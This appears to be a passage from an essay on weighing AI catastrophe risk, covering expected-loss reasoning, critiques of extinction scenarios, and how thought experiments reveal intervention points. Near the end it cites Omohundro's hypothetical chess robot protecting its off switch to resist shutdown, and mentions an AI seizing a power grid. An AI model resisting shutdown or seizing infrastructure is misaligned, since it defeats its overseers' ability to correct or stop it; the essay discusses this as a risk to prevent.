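"It only shows what could happen" is a good reply to a forecast, but people also use it to justify ignoring a risk, and it is a weaker argument for that.

Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose that a fire would cost a factory £2 million and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. Sprinklers would cost £10,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent. On average they save 0.008 × £2,000,000 = £16,000 a year, so they are worth buying even though there will probably be no fire. In general, a precaution that costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L by r is worth taking, on average, if

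r > C/L

For the sprinklers, C/L is half a percentage point. The owner needs to know only that sprinklers lower the probability of a fire by more than that, not exactly how likely a fire is. The greater the loss, the smaller the reduction has to be. Human extinction would be an enormous loss, so even a slight reduction in its probability could justify a large expense. Not all the people who worry about AI rely on slight probabilities, however. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent, if even roughly right, would be high enough to take seriously in any other field.

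The same formula gives absurd results if we apply it to every disaster we can imagine. If eight billion lives are at stake and a precaution would lead to eight deaths, the precaution only has to reduce the probability of disaster by one in a billion to be justified. We can't learn from a thought experiment whether it would do that, do a thousandth as much, or make disaster more likely. And if the mere possibility of a disaster were enough to justify acting against it, we would have to both stop and speed up work on superintelligence. A superintelligence might wipe out humanity, but so might a plague that it would have cured if people hadn't delayed it.

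Bareis and colleagues are more concerned that dramatic scenarios distract regulators from existing problems, such as police using AI against vulnerable groups and whole societies depending on infrastructure that a few companies own. One of their examples is a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, about harms from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They want people to pay less attention to the worst possible consequences and more to how AI is built into society, because any AI future would have to develop from that.

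This is good advice even for someone who fears extinction, since an AI system can't seize a power grid that nobody has connected it to. But it doesn't justify ignoring the worst outcomes, because some precautions have to be in place before the danger is obvious, just as a city has to build a flood wall before the flood.

So we need some idea of how likely the harm is, what we would give up by taking a precaution, and whether the precaution would work. A thought experiment helps little with the first two, but it can help with the third, because each step in the story is a place where someone might intervene. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, can resist a shutdown only if it can protect its off switch. The owner can block that step by putting the switch out of the robot's reach, without estimating how likely the other steps are.
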